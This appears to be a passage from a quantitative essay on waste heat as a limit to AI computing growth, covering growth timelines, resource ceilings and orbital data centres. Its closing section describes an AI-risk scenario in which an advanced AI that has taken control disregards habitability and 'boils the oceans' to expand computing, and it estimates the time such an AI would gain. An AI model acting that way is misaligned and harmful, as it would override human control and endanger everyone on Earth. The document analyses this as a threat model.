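With these corrections, f is about 40 times smaller. The main result falls to 1.9 × 10²¹ W, which is still impossible on Earth, but the optimistic result falls to 0.23 TW, a fifth of US generating capacity. The 75 TW in the running example could power over 300 such systems.

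The larger problem is the assumption that human-level intelligence needs as much computation as a detailed simulation of the brain's biology. The simulation, scaled up to a human brain, would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s to run in real time. That is 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate and far above the 10²¹ that he thinks is unlikely to be necessary. A simulation has to reproduce a neuron's internal chemistry, including chemistry that doesn't affect the signals the neuron sends.

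Stiefel and Coggan reject such shortcuts and do not accept success at limited tasks as proof of human-level intelligence. They are right that limited success is not proof, because AI systems still cannot do everything people can. But GPT-5 completes software tasks that take a person an hour, using roughly 0.2 to 2 kWh per task by Couch's energy figure. Simulating a human brain for that hour would use about 78 TWh, even at the corrected value of f. The equation therefore estimates the energy needed to simulate a brain in detail on today's computers, and it does not set a limit on AI.

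### More workers from better software

Better software raises the number of workers without adding heat. If it halves the operations needed for a workday, the same chips and power support twice as many workers. It can also reduce the time chips spend waiting for data, which raises the operations they deliver per joule.

Energy per task has fallen quickly. Bahi cites Google's report that the energy used by its median AI text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, through better hardware and software. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Chips' energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year at most, so it explains only a small part of the fall in cost. Software probably explains much of the rest, although cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also reduce prices.

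Some of the savings come from avoiding useless work. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* finds that accuracy stops improving beyond a certain number of reasoning tokens, so further tokens waste energy. *AgentStop* proposes stopping agents early when they are likely to fail.

Forethought estimates that software could eventually improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. It starts by attributing 10²⁴ operations to a human lifetime of learning, about what a brain would perform in 30 years at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In March 2025, it assumed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching human efficiency would reduce training computation by five orders of magnitude.

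Forethought then argues that AI could learn much more efficiently than people. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of the material they learn from is poor. The brain is also the product of evolution, a blind search within biological constraints. Forethought estimates that removing these limits would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15. The figure of 12 is the midpoint of that range.

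This estimate covers the computation needed to train a model, and the savings may not carry over to running one. A better learning method might produce the same model with a thousandth of the training computation, but generating each token would take as many operations as before. Some gains would carry over, for example if better training data allowed a smaller model to do the same work.

Even if all the gains carried over, multiplying the brain-equivalent totals by 10¹² would count five of the 12 orders of magnitude twice. Those five only bring AI up to the brain's efficiency, which the totals already assume. The other seven would reduce a worker's needs from 10¹⁵ to 10⁸ FLOP/s, and 75 TW of H100-class chips could then run about 10¹⁸ workers. GPT-5 would take at least 17 minutes to write one token at 10⁸ FLOP/s, so running a worker on that little computation would require a completely different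 kind of AI.

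## Estimating when growth would reach the bound

AI computing needs about 30 GW of electricity, and this demand has recently doubled every year. If it kept doubling, it would reach the 75 TW of the running example in about 11 years, around 2037. At 15% a year, the recent growth rate of data centers as a whole, it would take 52 years. The growth rate affects the date much more than the size of the heat budget does. Growth will probably slow long before AI uses 75 TW.

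### The time formula

Power that grows at a continuous yearly rate r increases by a factor of e<sup>rt</sup> in t years. Setting the result equal to the limit and solving for t gives

t = ln(power limit ÷ present power) ÷ r.

Going from 30 GW to 75 TW is a 2,500-fold increase, or a little over 11 doublings. The natural logarithm of 2,500 is 7.8, so at a constant exponential growth rate r, the increase would take 7.8 ÷ r.

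The formula uses a continuous growth rate, r, which equals ln(1 + g) for annual growth g. Growth of 50% a year gives an r of 0.405 and would reach the bound in 19 years. Using 0.5 directly would give less than 16. The difference is small for slow growth. The 15% and 3% in the table are already continuous rates. All dates count from the start of 2026.

| Yearly growth | r | What has grown at about this rate | Time to 75 TW | Extra time with a tenfold budget |
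|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 | Power for AI in 2025–26 | 11 years (2037) | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 0.405 | AI servers in 2027, by one forecast | 19 years (2045) | 5.7 years |
| 15% | 0.15 | All data centers in recent years | 52 years (2078) | 15 years |
| 3% | 0.03 | World electricity | 260 years (2280s) | 77 years |

A tenfold larger heat budget delays the date by only ln 10 ÷ r, which is less than six years at 50% growth a year. The power at the chips is uncertain by a factor of four either way, which moves the date by about three and a half years at that rate. Slowing growth from 50% to 15% delays it by 33 years.

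Most of the increase happens near the end. At 50% growth a year, AI would use 50 TW one year before reaching the limit, and the final year would add 25 TW, about seven times the electricity the world uses now.

The 30 GW includes cooling, but the 75 TW does not. Whole data centers draw 83 TW in the running example, and using that figure instead makes the dates about three months later at 50% growth. The dates are for when the heat would be released, and the ocean would delay much of the resulting warming by decades or longer.

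### AI's present power and its growth

The 30 GW is Epoch AI's estimate of what all the AI chips sold through 2025 would draw at full power. Actual use in 2025 was lower because about a fifth of the chips were not yet operating and the others did not always run at full power.

A separate forecast by the research firm Gartner, reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, supports a figure of about this size. Gartner expects AI servers to use 31% of data-center electricity in 2026, up from roughly 20% in 2025. It expects conventional servers and cooling to use about 195 terawatt-hours (TWh) each. If these three uses make up the total, AI servers would use about 175 TWh, an average of 20 GW. Adding a proportional share of the cooling brings the average to about 30 GW.

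The same forecast implies a total of about 565 TWh, or 64 GW, for data centers of all kinds. Using that total as AI's power would double the starting value, which at 50% growth would bring the date forward by less than two years. Using the growth rate of all data centers too could cause a larger error, because Gartner expects the electricity use of conventional servers to rise by only 1.2% in 2026.

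Adding up individual sites can't yet give the total, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered only 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Even for a known site, power is often inferred from visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) calculates a whole facility's power by multiplying the power of its computing equipment by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. Mixing figures for whole facilities with figures for computing equipment would therefore introduce an error of 20% to 40%.

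Forecasts also depend on what forecasters count. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares the main methods. One starts from equipment shipments and assumes a rate of use, while another starts from announced construction projects and assumes a completion rate. A growth rate calculated from estimates that used different methods can be badly wrong. For example, Forethought's estimate of AI's share of world electricity implies about 7 GW for AI in early 2025. Comparing this with Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW would suggest that power had quadrupled in under a year.

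Growth figures are easier to find for computing capacity than for power use. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) reports Stanford's estimate that AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Li found 2.6-fold growth for the year to mid-2026. Part of this growth comes from more efficient chips, so power use grows more slowly. If efficiency improves by 28% to 40% a year, 2.6-fold growth in capacity requires 1.9 to 2.0 times as much power each year, and 3.3-fold growth requires 2.4 to 2.6 times as much.

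Gartner's figures also imply that AI servers' electricity use roughly doubles in 2026 and then grows by about 47% in 2027, to 258 TWh. The first two rows of the table therefore represent the recent pace and a forecast of slower growth.

Treating growth in computing as growth in power is a serious error. If AI's power use grew 3.3-fold a year, as computing does, it would rise from 30 GW to 75 TW in under seven years. If it doubled every year, that would take 11 years.

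### What changes when chips stop improving

While chips improve, computing can grow faster than power:

growth in computing = growth in power × growth in efficiency.

If power grows by a factor of 1.5 and efficiency by a factor of 1.4, computing grows by a factor of 2.1. Once either power or efficiency stops growing, computing can grow only as fast as the other.

If chips improved by 40% a year from Rubin's FP16 rating, they would reach the modelled CMOS limit in about 2041. The next table combines that date with the four growth rates for power.

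| Growth in power | Growth in computing at first | First limit reached | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8-fold a year | Power, 2037 | Computing grows 40% a year until 2041 |
| 50% | 2.1-fold a year | Efficiency, 2041 | Computing grows 50% a year until 2045 |
| 15% | 1.6-fold a year | Efficiency, 2041 | Computing grows about 16% a year until 2078 |
| 3% | 1.4-fold a year | Efficiency, 2041 | Computing grows 3% a year until the 2280s |

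Once growth reaches both limits, the total number of operations per second stays constant, though better software could still get more useful work out of those operations. Reversible computers or other new technology could also raise the efficiency limit.

The end of efficiency gains might make power use grow faster, if companies tried to keep computing growing at its old rate. In the 50% case, AI would use about 13 TW in 2041. If its computing kept doubling slightly faster than once a year through added power alone, it would use up the remaining heat allowance in a little over two years instead of four. But each addition to computing would require more electricity than before, which would be a reason to build less.

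Supercomputers illustrate how much efficiency contributed to past growth in computing. *Bit operations*, another post on Laughlin's blog, finds that their efficiency rose about 1,000-fold in twenty years, or 41% a year. The combined speed of the ten fastest rose a little less than 10,000-fold, or at most 58% a year. If efficiency among the ten fastest followed the general trend, their power use grew by no more than 12% a year. Without the efficiency gains, it would have had to grow almost five times as fast to achieve the same growth in speed.

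The post projects that supercomputers will reach the Landauer limit in about fifty years. The projection assumes steady improvement far beyond the modelled limit of CMOS, which would require a change of technology.

### Dates based on all human energy use

Murphy assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, which multiplies it by ten every century. Starting from 18 TW, he gets about 100 TW in 2100 and 1,000 TW in 2200. In just over 400 years, energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and waste heat would bring the surface to the boiling point. At the same rate, energy use would reach a heat budget of 500 TW in about 145 years.

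The calculation is not a forecast. Past growth depended on a rising population and fossil fuels, and Murphy points out that growth has already slowed over the last fifty years.

His rate does matter if AI grows slowly. In the running example, uses other than computing receive 250 TW of the heat budget. If they grew from today's 20 TW at 2.3% a year, they would use up their half in about 110 years. AI growing at 3% a year would still be 150 years from its own limit, so other uses would start taking up AI's half before AI could use it.

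Balbi and Lingam study the same kind of growth in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. They start in 1800, when people used an average of about 0.7 TW, and consider growth of 1%, 2% and 3% a year. Their two main thresholds are biodiversity collapse at about 6 K of warming and a moist greenhouse effect at about 42 K. They conclude that with growth of around 1% a year, a planet could become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

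Without feedbacks, 6 K of warming takes about 10,000 TW. Starting from 0.7 TW in 1800, energy use would reach that level in about 960 years at 1% annual growth and 480 years at 2%. The 2% projection is too high for the present, though, since it puts current energy use at almost 60 TW, three times the actual amount. Starting from today's 20 TW, it would take about 310 more years at 2%.

The growth rate matters more than the starting value or the power source, as Balbi and Lingam emphasize. In their simplified model, getting all energy from solar panels cuts the added heat to 30% at best. At 2% growth, that delays any given warming by about 60 years.

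Their calculation of the longest possible lifespan is less reliable. It uses the habitable zone, the range of starlight in which a planet can keep liquid water on its surface. They find that a growing civilization would leave this zone at only 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which measures a civilization's power use logarithmically. This is 320 to 1,000 TW, which by their own formula would warm Earth by at most 0.6 K.

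A unit error would explain the result. Astronomers usually give the edges of the habitable zone as multiples of the sunlight Earth receives, and the published power fits if the calculation treats those multiples as watts per square metre. Correcting this would multiply the maximum power by 1,360 and add about 725 years at 1% growth. The lifespan at that rate would then be well over 1,000 years, but the estimates for 6 K and 42 K of warming would not change.

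In the working paper that Centauri Dreams describes, Laughlin, Adams and colleagues considered only computing and expected that in about a century it would need more power than Earth receives from the Sun. Growing from 30 GW to 173,000 TW in 100 years takes a continuous growth rate of about 16% a year. At that rate, AI would reach the 75 TW limit in half that time, 50 years.

They name two ways to avoid the shortage if practical reversible computers do not arrive soon. The economy could stop depending on ever more computing, or it could stop growing exponentially. They also consider growth beyond Earth. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes their idea of building computers from the carbon-rich dust that ageing stars give off.

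### Nachtrieb and Smith's 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat could bring Earth's surface to 373 K in 67 years. They use k = 10 for this limit and r = 0.15, so t = k/r = 10 ÷ 0.15. The estimate assumes that the world's total energy use, about 20 TW, grows as fast as data centers do.

*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) treats this starting value as demand from data centers alone, but the full paper lists coal, oil, gas and uranium as the value's components. The 15% growth rate comes from International Energy Agency figures for the world's data centers over the past five years. World energy use grew only 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, and at that rate the boiling point would be about 470 years away.

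Nachtrieb and Smith also count all data center electricity use as AI's. They write that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but Forethought gives about that share for all data centers.

The table separates the effects of the starting power, the limit and the growth rate.

| Starting power | Limit | Growth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy, 20 TW | Boiling, 440,000 TW | 15% | 67 years |
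| All energy, 20 TW | Boiling, 440,000 TW | 2.1% | 470 years |
| AI, 30 GW | Boiling, 440,000 TW | 15% | 110 years |
| AI, 30 GW | Running example, 75 TW | 15% | 52 years |
| AI, 30 GW | Running example, 75 TW | 100% | 11 years |

Starting from AI's own power adds 43 years to the published date, and using a limit that people could live with subtracts 58. The result happens to be fairly close to 67 years, but it is the time until warming of less than 1 K instead of boiling oceans.

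A smaller problem is that the calculation mixes two kinds of temperature. The formula for k gives 10.0 only if Earth starts at about 255 K, the temperature at which it radiates to space, but the limit of 373 K is a surface temperature. Starting from a surface temperature of 288 K halves the heat needed, to about 220,000 TW, but brings the date forward by only five years because the growth is exponential.

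Nachtrieb and Smith also project that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world in about 2050. If AI's share was 1.5% in 2024 and its use grew 15% a year, this would happen in 2052 if all other use stayed constant. It would happen in about 2056 if other use grew 2% a year, as their simulation assumes.

In their conference abstract, Nachtrieb and Smith write that AI could cause 15% growth in total electricity use. That is possible in principle, but only after AI accounts for a large share of that use. If AI uses 1% of electricity and doubles in a year while everything else stays the same, total use rises by 1%.

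### Zhu and Zhu's 6.5 years

Zhu and Zhu's countdown to 1.5 °C of warming mainly reflects greenhouse gases, and data centers hardly affect it. All data centers together use 64 GW, about 0.01% of the roughly 700 TW energy imbalance in the calculation. If all their electricity came from fuels, waste heat at power stations would triple the total to about 0.03% of the imbalance, and switching off every data center would still delay the date by less than a day.

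Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that heat from AI is minor at present, but their equation for the future does not reflect this. It sets the energy imbalance equal to existing human waste heat plus heat from AI, minus the heat that AI saves. For this to hold, existing waste heat would have to be about 700 TW, 35 times what people actually release.

They also suggest that rapid growth in AI could cut the time remaining to four or five years. To use up their budget of 1.42 × 10²³ joules that quickly, AI would have to add an average of 200 to 430 TW of heat over that period. It now produces at most about 0.09 TW, including heat from power stations. Doubling every year for five years would bring this to less than 3 TW.

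In the first part of their work, Zhu and Zhu give no date. They argue only that heat will become the main obstacle to AI in the coming decades if present growth continues. Because this claim is conditional, it is consistent with the 11 to 19 years in the first table. They define a maximum rate at which Earth can shed heat but do not give its value in watts, so their four possible paths for civilization cannot be dated.

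### The case for continued fast growth

AI could keep growing quickly if it also automated the work of building power stations, chip factories and data centers. *The Industrial Explosion*, another Forethought analysis, tentatively estimates that if AI did the thinking, robots could build enough new robots to double their number in around a year with current physical technology. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

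If power for AI grew at the same rate as the robots, it would reach 75 TW in 11 years with one-year doublings and in 68 years with six-year doublings. It would take less than a year with one-month doublings and over a century with ten-year doublings, though Forethought considers a doubling time of one year more plausible than either.

Forethought thinks growth could be faster still if AI quickly developed much better technology, such as advanced nanotechnology. The growth rate stays constant if technology does and resources allow, but improving technology can shorten the doubling time, in which case the time formula would give dates that are too late.

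The one-year doubling requires AI that can do the intellectual work of running an entire industry, which present systems can't. It describes what might be physically possible with abundant AI labour, so permits, local opposition and a lack of customers could slow actual growth. The doubling also can't simply start from today's robots, because most of them do narrow tasks in factories that people run.

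Chips that use less energy per task might also fail to slow the growth in power use, because they make AI cheaper and people could respond by using more of it. Nachtrieb and Smith cite work by Turliuk and Sterman on such feedbacks.

### Why growth would probably slow

AI's power use can double every year partly because it is still a small part of the electricity supply. The 30 GW is less than 1% of the 3.5 TW the world uses on average. AI can take a larger share for a while, but after that its power use can grow only as fast as people build new generating capacity.

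A calculation in two stages allows for this:

t = ln(P₁ ÷ P₀) ÷ r₁ + ln(P₂ ÷ P₁) ÷ r₂.

P₀ is the present power, P₁ is the power at which the growth rate changes, and P₂ is the limit. Suppose AI's power use doubles every year until it reaches P₁ = 1.75 TW, half of today's electricity use, which takes about six years. The table shows the total time to reach P₂ for different growth rates after that.

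| Growth after 1.75 TW | Second stage | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 5 years | 11 years |
| 15% a year | 25 years | 31 years |
| Doubling every six years | 33 years | 38 years |
| 2.9% a year, like recent world electricity | 130 years | 136 years |

Six more years of fast growth would therefore be weak evidence of when AI would reach the heat limit. The timing depends mainly on whether AI can speed up the construction of power supplies in the second stage.

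Current data-center projects are growing fast, but they take time to build. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project led by OpenAI, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, with most of its sites still under construction. Epoch AI projects that it will exceed 9 GW by 2029, a thirtyfold increase in about three years, though from a very small start. Zhu and Zhu note more generally that developers can change algorithms within weeks, while mines, factories and power grids take much longer to expand.

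Construction costs would become a problem long before heat. If Stargate's whole $500 billion pays for 9 GW, each gigawatt costs about $55 billion. At that price, the 83 TW of data centers in the running example would cost $4.6 quadrillion, which is 22 times the forecast of world output in 2025 cited by DSHR's Blog ($209 trillion).

Even a small fraction of that expansion would need enormous investment. A tenth of world output, about $21 trillion a year, would pay for roughly 380 GW of new data centers each year. AI would need that much construction by about 2029 or 2030 if its power use doubled annually, and by about 2034 if it grew 50% a year. Sustaining either growth rate after that would take an ever larger share of the economy unless data centers became much cheaper or the economy grew much faster.

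Chip production would have to expand by a similar factor. If a Rubin chip and the equipment around it use 4.6 kW, the 75 TW could run about 16 billion of them, about 800 times the roughly 20 million AI chips in data centers in August 2026. Fewer chips would be needed if each used more power, but factories would still have to make enough equipment to use 2,500 times as much power.

Nachtrieb and Smith list other forces besides higher electricity prices that could slow AI's growth. Developers could run out of good text for training by 2032. Nachtrieb and Smith also expect that a shift from training models to running them will reduce the need for power, since a single request uses far less energy than training does. This last reason is weak because total energy use also depends on the number of requests, and billions of people and automated agents could make many more.

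## Whether heat would be the limit that binds

Heat would limit computing only after people had overcome several tighter limits. At today's pace, chip factories could sustain about 0.15 TW of data centers, and the world's copper reserves would be enough for about 33 TW with present wiring, while the running example needs 83 TW. At that scale, heat is the tighter limit for fission and fusion power, but solar panels on dark ground would run short of land first. Moving computers into orbit would raise the heat limit, but satellites in low orbits would still send part of their heat to Earth.

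### Other ceilings in terawatts

The table gives each ceiling as electricity for data centers, for comparison with the 83 TW in the running example. The figures for uranium and copper are round numbers.

| Ceiling | Assumptions | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | 30 GW of new AI data centers a year, five-year life | 0.15 TW |
| Uranium in ordinary reactors | 8 million tonnes used over 50 years | 0.8 TW |
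| Copper | 1 billion tonnes of reserves, 30 tonnes per megawatt | 33 TW |
| Heat from fission | Computing's half of the 500 TW budget | 83 TW |
| Uranium in breeder reactors | 8 million tonnes used over 50 years | 130 TW |
| Sunlit land | Panels on a tenth of all land | 600 TW |
| Heat from solar panels | Computing's half of the budget, ground reflecting 15% | 1,000 TW |

The capacity that factories can sustain is their yearly output multiplied by the life of the equipment. Sustaining 83 TW with equipment that lasts five years would take 16.6 TW of new data centers a year, about 550 times the present rate. Factory output is the limit that binds today, but people can raise it by building more factories.

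An ordinary reactor needs about 200 tonnes of natural uranium to supply one gigawatt for a year. At 83 TW, these reactors would use up the 8 million tonnes of known uranium in six months. Breeder reactors, which turn the common form of uranium into fuel, need only about 1.2 tonnes per gigawatt-year, so the same uranium would last 80 years. Seawater holds another 4.5 billion tonnes at a very low concentration. The fission plants in the running example would therefore have to be breeders or use uranium from the sea.

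Fusion has far more fuel. Fusing all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the ocean would release about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, enough to produce computing's 250 TW of heat for two billion years. Early fusion plants would probably also need lithium, which is much scarcer.

Solar panels supplying 83 TW would cover 2.1 million km², or 1.4% of all land. On ground that reflects 15% of sunlight, they would add only 21 TW of heat. Powering the running example this way would leave it far from both the land limit and the heat limit.

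### Whether materials would run out first

Forethought expects energy to limit the number of robots on Earth before raw materials do. The human body is made mostly of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, so a machine with human abilities need not contain scarce elements. Forethought adds that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or improved their mines. It acknowledges that materials could still slow growth.

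The same argument applies to computers, since the brain computes with those common elements too. But it describes what is possible at the limit of technology. Present data centers contain 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so 83 TW would take 2.5 billion tonnes, which is two and a half times the world's reserves and more than a century of mining at today's rate.

Copper reserves include only the deposits that are profitable to mine now, so higher prices would enlarge them. Aluminium can replace copper in most cables and is one of the most common elements in Earth's crust. These adjustments took decades in the past, but an industry that doubled every year would have only a few years to make them. Copper is therefore more likely to delay growth than to stop it.

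The world has enough silicon for the 16 billion Rubin chips in the running example, but making the wafers would be harder. If each chip and its memory used 0.02 m² of wafer, they would contain about 600,000 tonnes of silicon in all, less than the world refines in a year. Replacing the chips every five years would take 64 million m² of wafer a year, about eight times the present output for all chips, and most existing factories cannot make the most advanced chips.

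Local opposition could bind sooner than any of these limits. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centers in the 2026 midterm elections.

### Plans for computing in orbit

Google and the rocket company SpaceX have both published plans for data centers in orbit. Google's is a research effort called Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes satellites that carry Google's AI chips and exchange data by laser. Its example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, flying 650 km above Earth.

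The satellites would follow the line between day and night, where the sun almost never sets. A panel there can receive up to eight times as much sunlight a year as one at mid-latitudes on the ground. The paper estimates that this band of orbits has room for "terawatts" of computing. The running example needs 75 TW, so it would probably have to use other orbits too.

SpaceX's plan is much larger. On January 30, 2026, the company applied to the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km, according to the commission's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX called the system a first step towards a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power.

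The FCC approved the application on November 25, 2026, for altitudes up to 1,002 km. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that the approval covers backup radio links and leaves some questions about debris open, especially above 600 km. SpaceX has to operate one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035 and all of it by November 2040.

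Each satellite's solar panels would produce up to 250 kW, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million satellites would produce at most 250 GW, which is eight times what AI uses now but only a three-hundredth of the running example. The SpaceX board has given Musk an incentive to build on a larger scale, granting him 60.4 million shares on the condition that the company deploys 100 TW of computing in orbit, according to SpaceWar.

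Both companies give reasons other than the planet's heat for moving computing to orbit. Google cites AI's growing energy demand and the savings in land and water. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX says that orbital computing can expand faster than data centers on the ground, with lower emissions and less disruption of land. Zhu and Zhu do argue from heat, describing orbit as a way to isolate the heat of computing from the biosphere.

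### Radiators and the heat that reaches Earth

A satellite has no air or water to carry its heat away, so it has to radiate all of it. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfect radiator at 320 K (47 °C) emits

5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 320⁴ = 595 W/m²

from each side. A real surface emits about 90% of this and also absorbs some infrared from Earth, which leaves about 480 W/m² per side. With both sides radiating, 1 GW needs about 1 km² of radiator.

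The solar panels would be larger than the radiators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume 22% efficiency and 90% packing for existing satellites. Such panels produce about 270 W/m², so 1 GW needs 3.7 km². The running example's 75 TW would need about 280,000 km² of panels and 78,000 km² of radiators.

Hotter radiators can be much smaller. New Atlas reports that SpaceX's satellite has 110 m² of double-sided radiator. At 320 K, the radiator could shed only about 106 kW. To shed the full 250 kW continuously, it would have to run at about 390 K (117 °C), hotter than most chips tolerate. The computers may therefore draw much less than the panels' peak on average, or the published dimensions may be incomplete.

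A satellite in low orbit sends part of its heat to Earth. At 650 km, a vertical flat panel sends about 24% of its infrared towards the planet. The solar panels absorb about 4 W of sunlight for every watt of electricity they produce, and all 4 W eventually leave the satellite as infrared from the panels and radiators. About 1 W of this reaches Earth, so the heat multiplier m is close to 1.

By this estimate, 75 TW of computing at 650 km would add at most about 75 TW of heat to Earth. Running the same computers on the ground would add 250 TW with fission plants, but only 21 TW with solar panels on fairly dark ground. The true figure for satellites would be somewhat lower, because the upper atmosphere absorbs some of the infrared and radiates part of it back to space. Satellites that pass between Earth and the Sun would also shade the planet. In geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, Earth fills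 so little of the sky that m would fall to about 0.02.

### Repaying the heat of the launch

Zhu and Zhu point out that a rocket launch releases heat on Earth, so an orbital data center has to run long enough to avoid releasing at least that much heat here. They do not calculate how long that would take, but it can be estimated from fuel prices.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that propellant for SpaceX's Starship costs about $8 per kilogram of payload, using prices of $200 a tonne for liquid oxygen and up to $700 a tonne for methane. If the engines burn 3.6 kg of oxygen with each kilogram of methane, $8 buys about 26 kg of propellant, including 5.6 kg of methane. Burning that methane releases about 280 million joules. Including the energy used to make and cool the propellants, the total is roughly 300 million joules per kilogram of payload.

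The time to repay this heat is

t = (satellite mass × launch heat per kilogram) ÷ heat saved per second.

TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* gives a planning figure of 100 kW of computing per ton, or 10 kg per kilowatt. At that ratio, the launch releases 3 billion joules per kilowatt of computing. A computer on the ground running on fission power adds 3.3 kW of heat to Earth for each kilowatt at the chips, while a satellite at 650 km adds about 1 kW. The satellite therefore adds 2.3 kW less, which offsets the heat from its launch in about 15 days. At 20 kg per kilowatt, close to the ratio of existing Starlink satellites, offsetting the launch heat takes a month.

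A ground computer running on solar panels on fairly dark ground adds only about 0.3 kW of heat. Compared with that, the same satellite never saves enough heat to offset its launch. A satellite in a much higher orbit would, but reaching that orbit takes more fuel.

Launches would release little heat even at the scale of the running example. If satellites weighed 10 kg per kilowatt and lasted five years, maintaining 75 TW would take 150 million tonnes of launches a year. These would release about 1.4 TW of heat on average, enough to warm the planet by 0.002 K. If the methane came from natural gas, the launches would also emit about 2.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which would cause far more warming, about 0.1 K over a century.

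### The dispute over cost and feasibility

Musk said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years, according to The Next Web. He argued that solar power costs a tenth as much in orbit as on the ground because it needs no batteries there, and that a radiator facing away from the Sun, towards a 3 K background, solves the cooling problem. The cold background helps very little, because the heat a radiator emits depends on its own temperature.

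Google's estimate is more cautious. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that at the present launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, launching a Starlink-type satellite costs $14,700 per kilowatt for each year of its life. At $200 per kilogram, this would fall to about $810, within the $570 to $3,000 that US data centers pay for a kilowatt-year of electricity. They think the launch price could reach $200 per kilogram around 2035 if it kept falling by 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. Reaching it by then would take about 180 Starship flights a year.

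This comparison favours orbit because it counts the launch but not the satellite, and because it uses the mass of communications satellites, which have much smaller radiators and no AI chips. The paper says it is not a full economic analysis.

Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that 1,000 AI chips in orbit would need more than 16 tonnes of hardware. Launching it on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket would cost about $74,000 per chip, more than twice the $30,000 price of the chip itself. At SpaceX's long-term target for Starship, the launch would cost only $1,600 per chip. The economic case therefore depends almost entirely on Starship, whose launch costs are still unproven.

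Radiation seems to be a smaller problem than cost. Google's test chips survived 20 times the dose expected over five years, although their memory began to show irregularities at about three times the expected dose. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect roughly one silent error per 3 million requests, a rate they consider acceptable for running models but not yet proven safe for training them. They leave cooling and repairs for later work. Satellites would have to carry spare chips because technicians couldn't replace failed ones as they do on the ground.

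SpaceX's rival Amazon called the plan for one million data center satellites a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX itself warned investors, in its filing for a stock-market listing, that the technology is unproven and may never become commercially viable. It still expects the first AI satellites as early as 2028, according to its *S-1/A* (2026), a version of that filing.

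Launch mass is the clearest obstacle to reaching the scale of the heat limit. Eka (2026), in *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, reports that SpaceX's target of adding 100 GW a year requires launching about a million tonnes annually, compared with about 3,000 tonnes worldwide today. If the hardware lasts five years, that rate would sustain only 0.5 TW. Sustaining 75 TW would take 150 million tonnes a year, or 86 Starship launches every hour at 200 tonnes each.

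Collisions would also become harder to avoid. SpaceX calculates that its million satellites would occupy 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. The running example would need 300 million satellites of that size, which would create 90,000 times as many pairs that could collide. Building satellites on the Moon might avoid the launches from Earth. SpaceX plans an electromagnetic launcher there, but this would first require a lunar industry.

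### Whether anyone would stop at the heat limit

Waste heat limits computing only if those in control of the computers care about the warming. In online discussions of AI risk, some people expect an advanced AI to "boil the oceans", because expanding computing and energy production as fast as possible would mean disregarding whether Earth remained habitable. Others reply that this would save little time, since industry could soon expand into space, and that human preferences would still have some influence even if AI took control.

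The outcome is physically possible if the AI has fusion. Heating the whole ocean to 100 °C takes about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, and fusing the ocean's deuterium would release about 30,000 times as much. Fission of all known uranium would supply only about a thousandth of the heat needed, even in breeder reactors, and uranium from seawater would also fall somewhat short.

Machines could produce this heat without being very large. By one estimate in the debate, advanced nanotechnology would give off 10 kW of heat per kilogram. At that rate, 16 kg for each of ten billion people would produce 1,600 TW, which would eventually warm Earth by about 2.4 K. Reaching Nachtrieb and Smith's 440,000 TW would take about 275 times as much nanotechnology. At that power, the whole ocean would take almost 40 years to reach the boiling point, though the surface would become deadly much earlier.

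The main disagreement is about how much time an AI would gain. One participant thought the gain would be at most several years and more probably a few days, although a few months seemed plausible. The answer depends on how large industry in space already is when industry on Earth reaches the heat limit. If both would grow at the same rate, the time saved by ignoring the limit is roughly

doubling time × log₂(industry on Earth ÷ industry in space).

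| Industry in space | Doubling every year | Doubling every month | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of Earth's | 10 years | 10 months | 10 days |
| A tenth of Earth's | 3.3 years | 3.3 months | 3.3 days |

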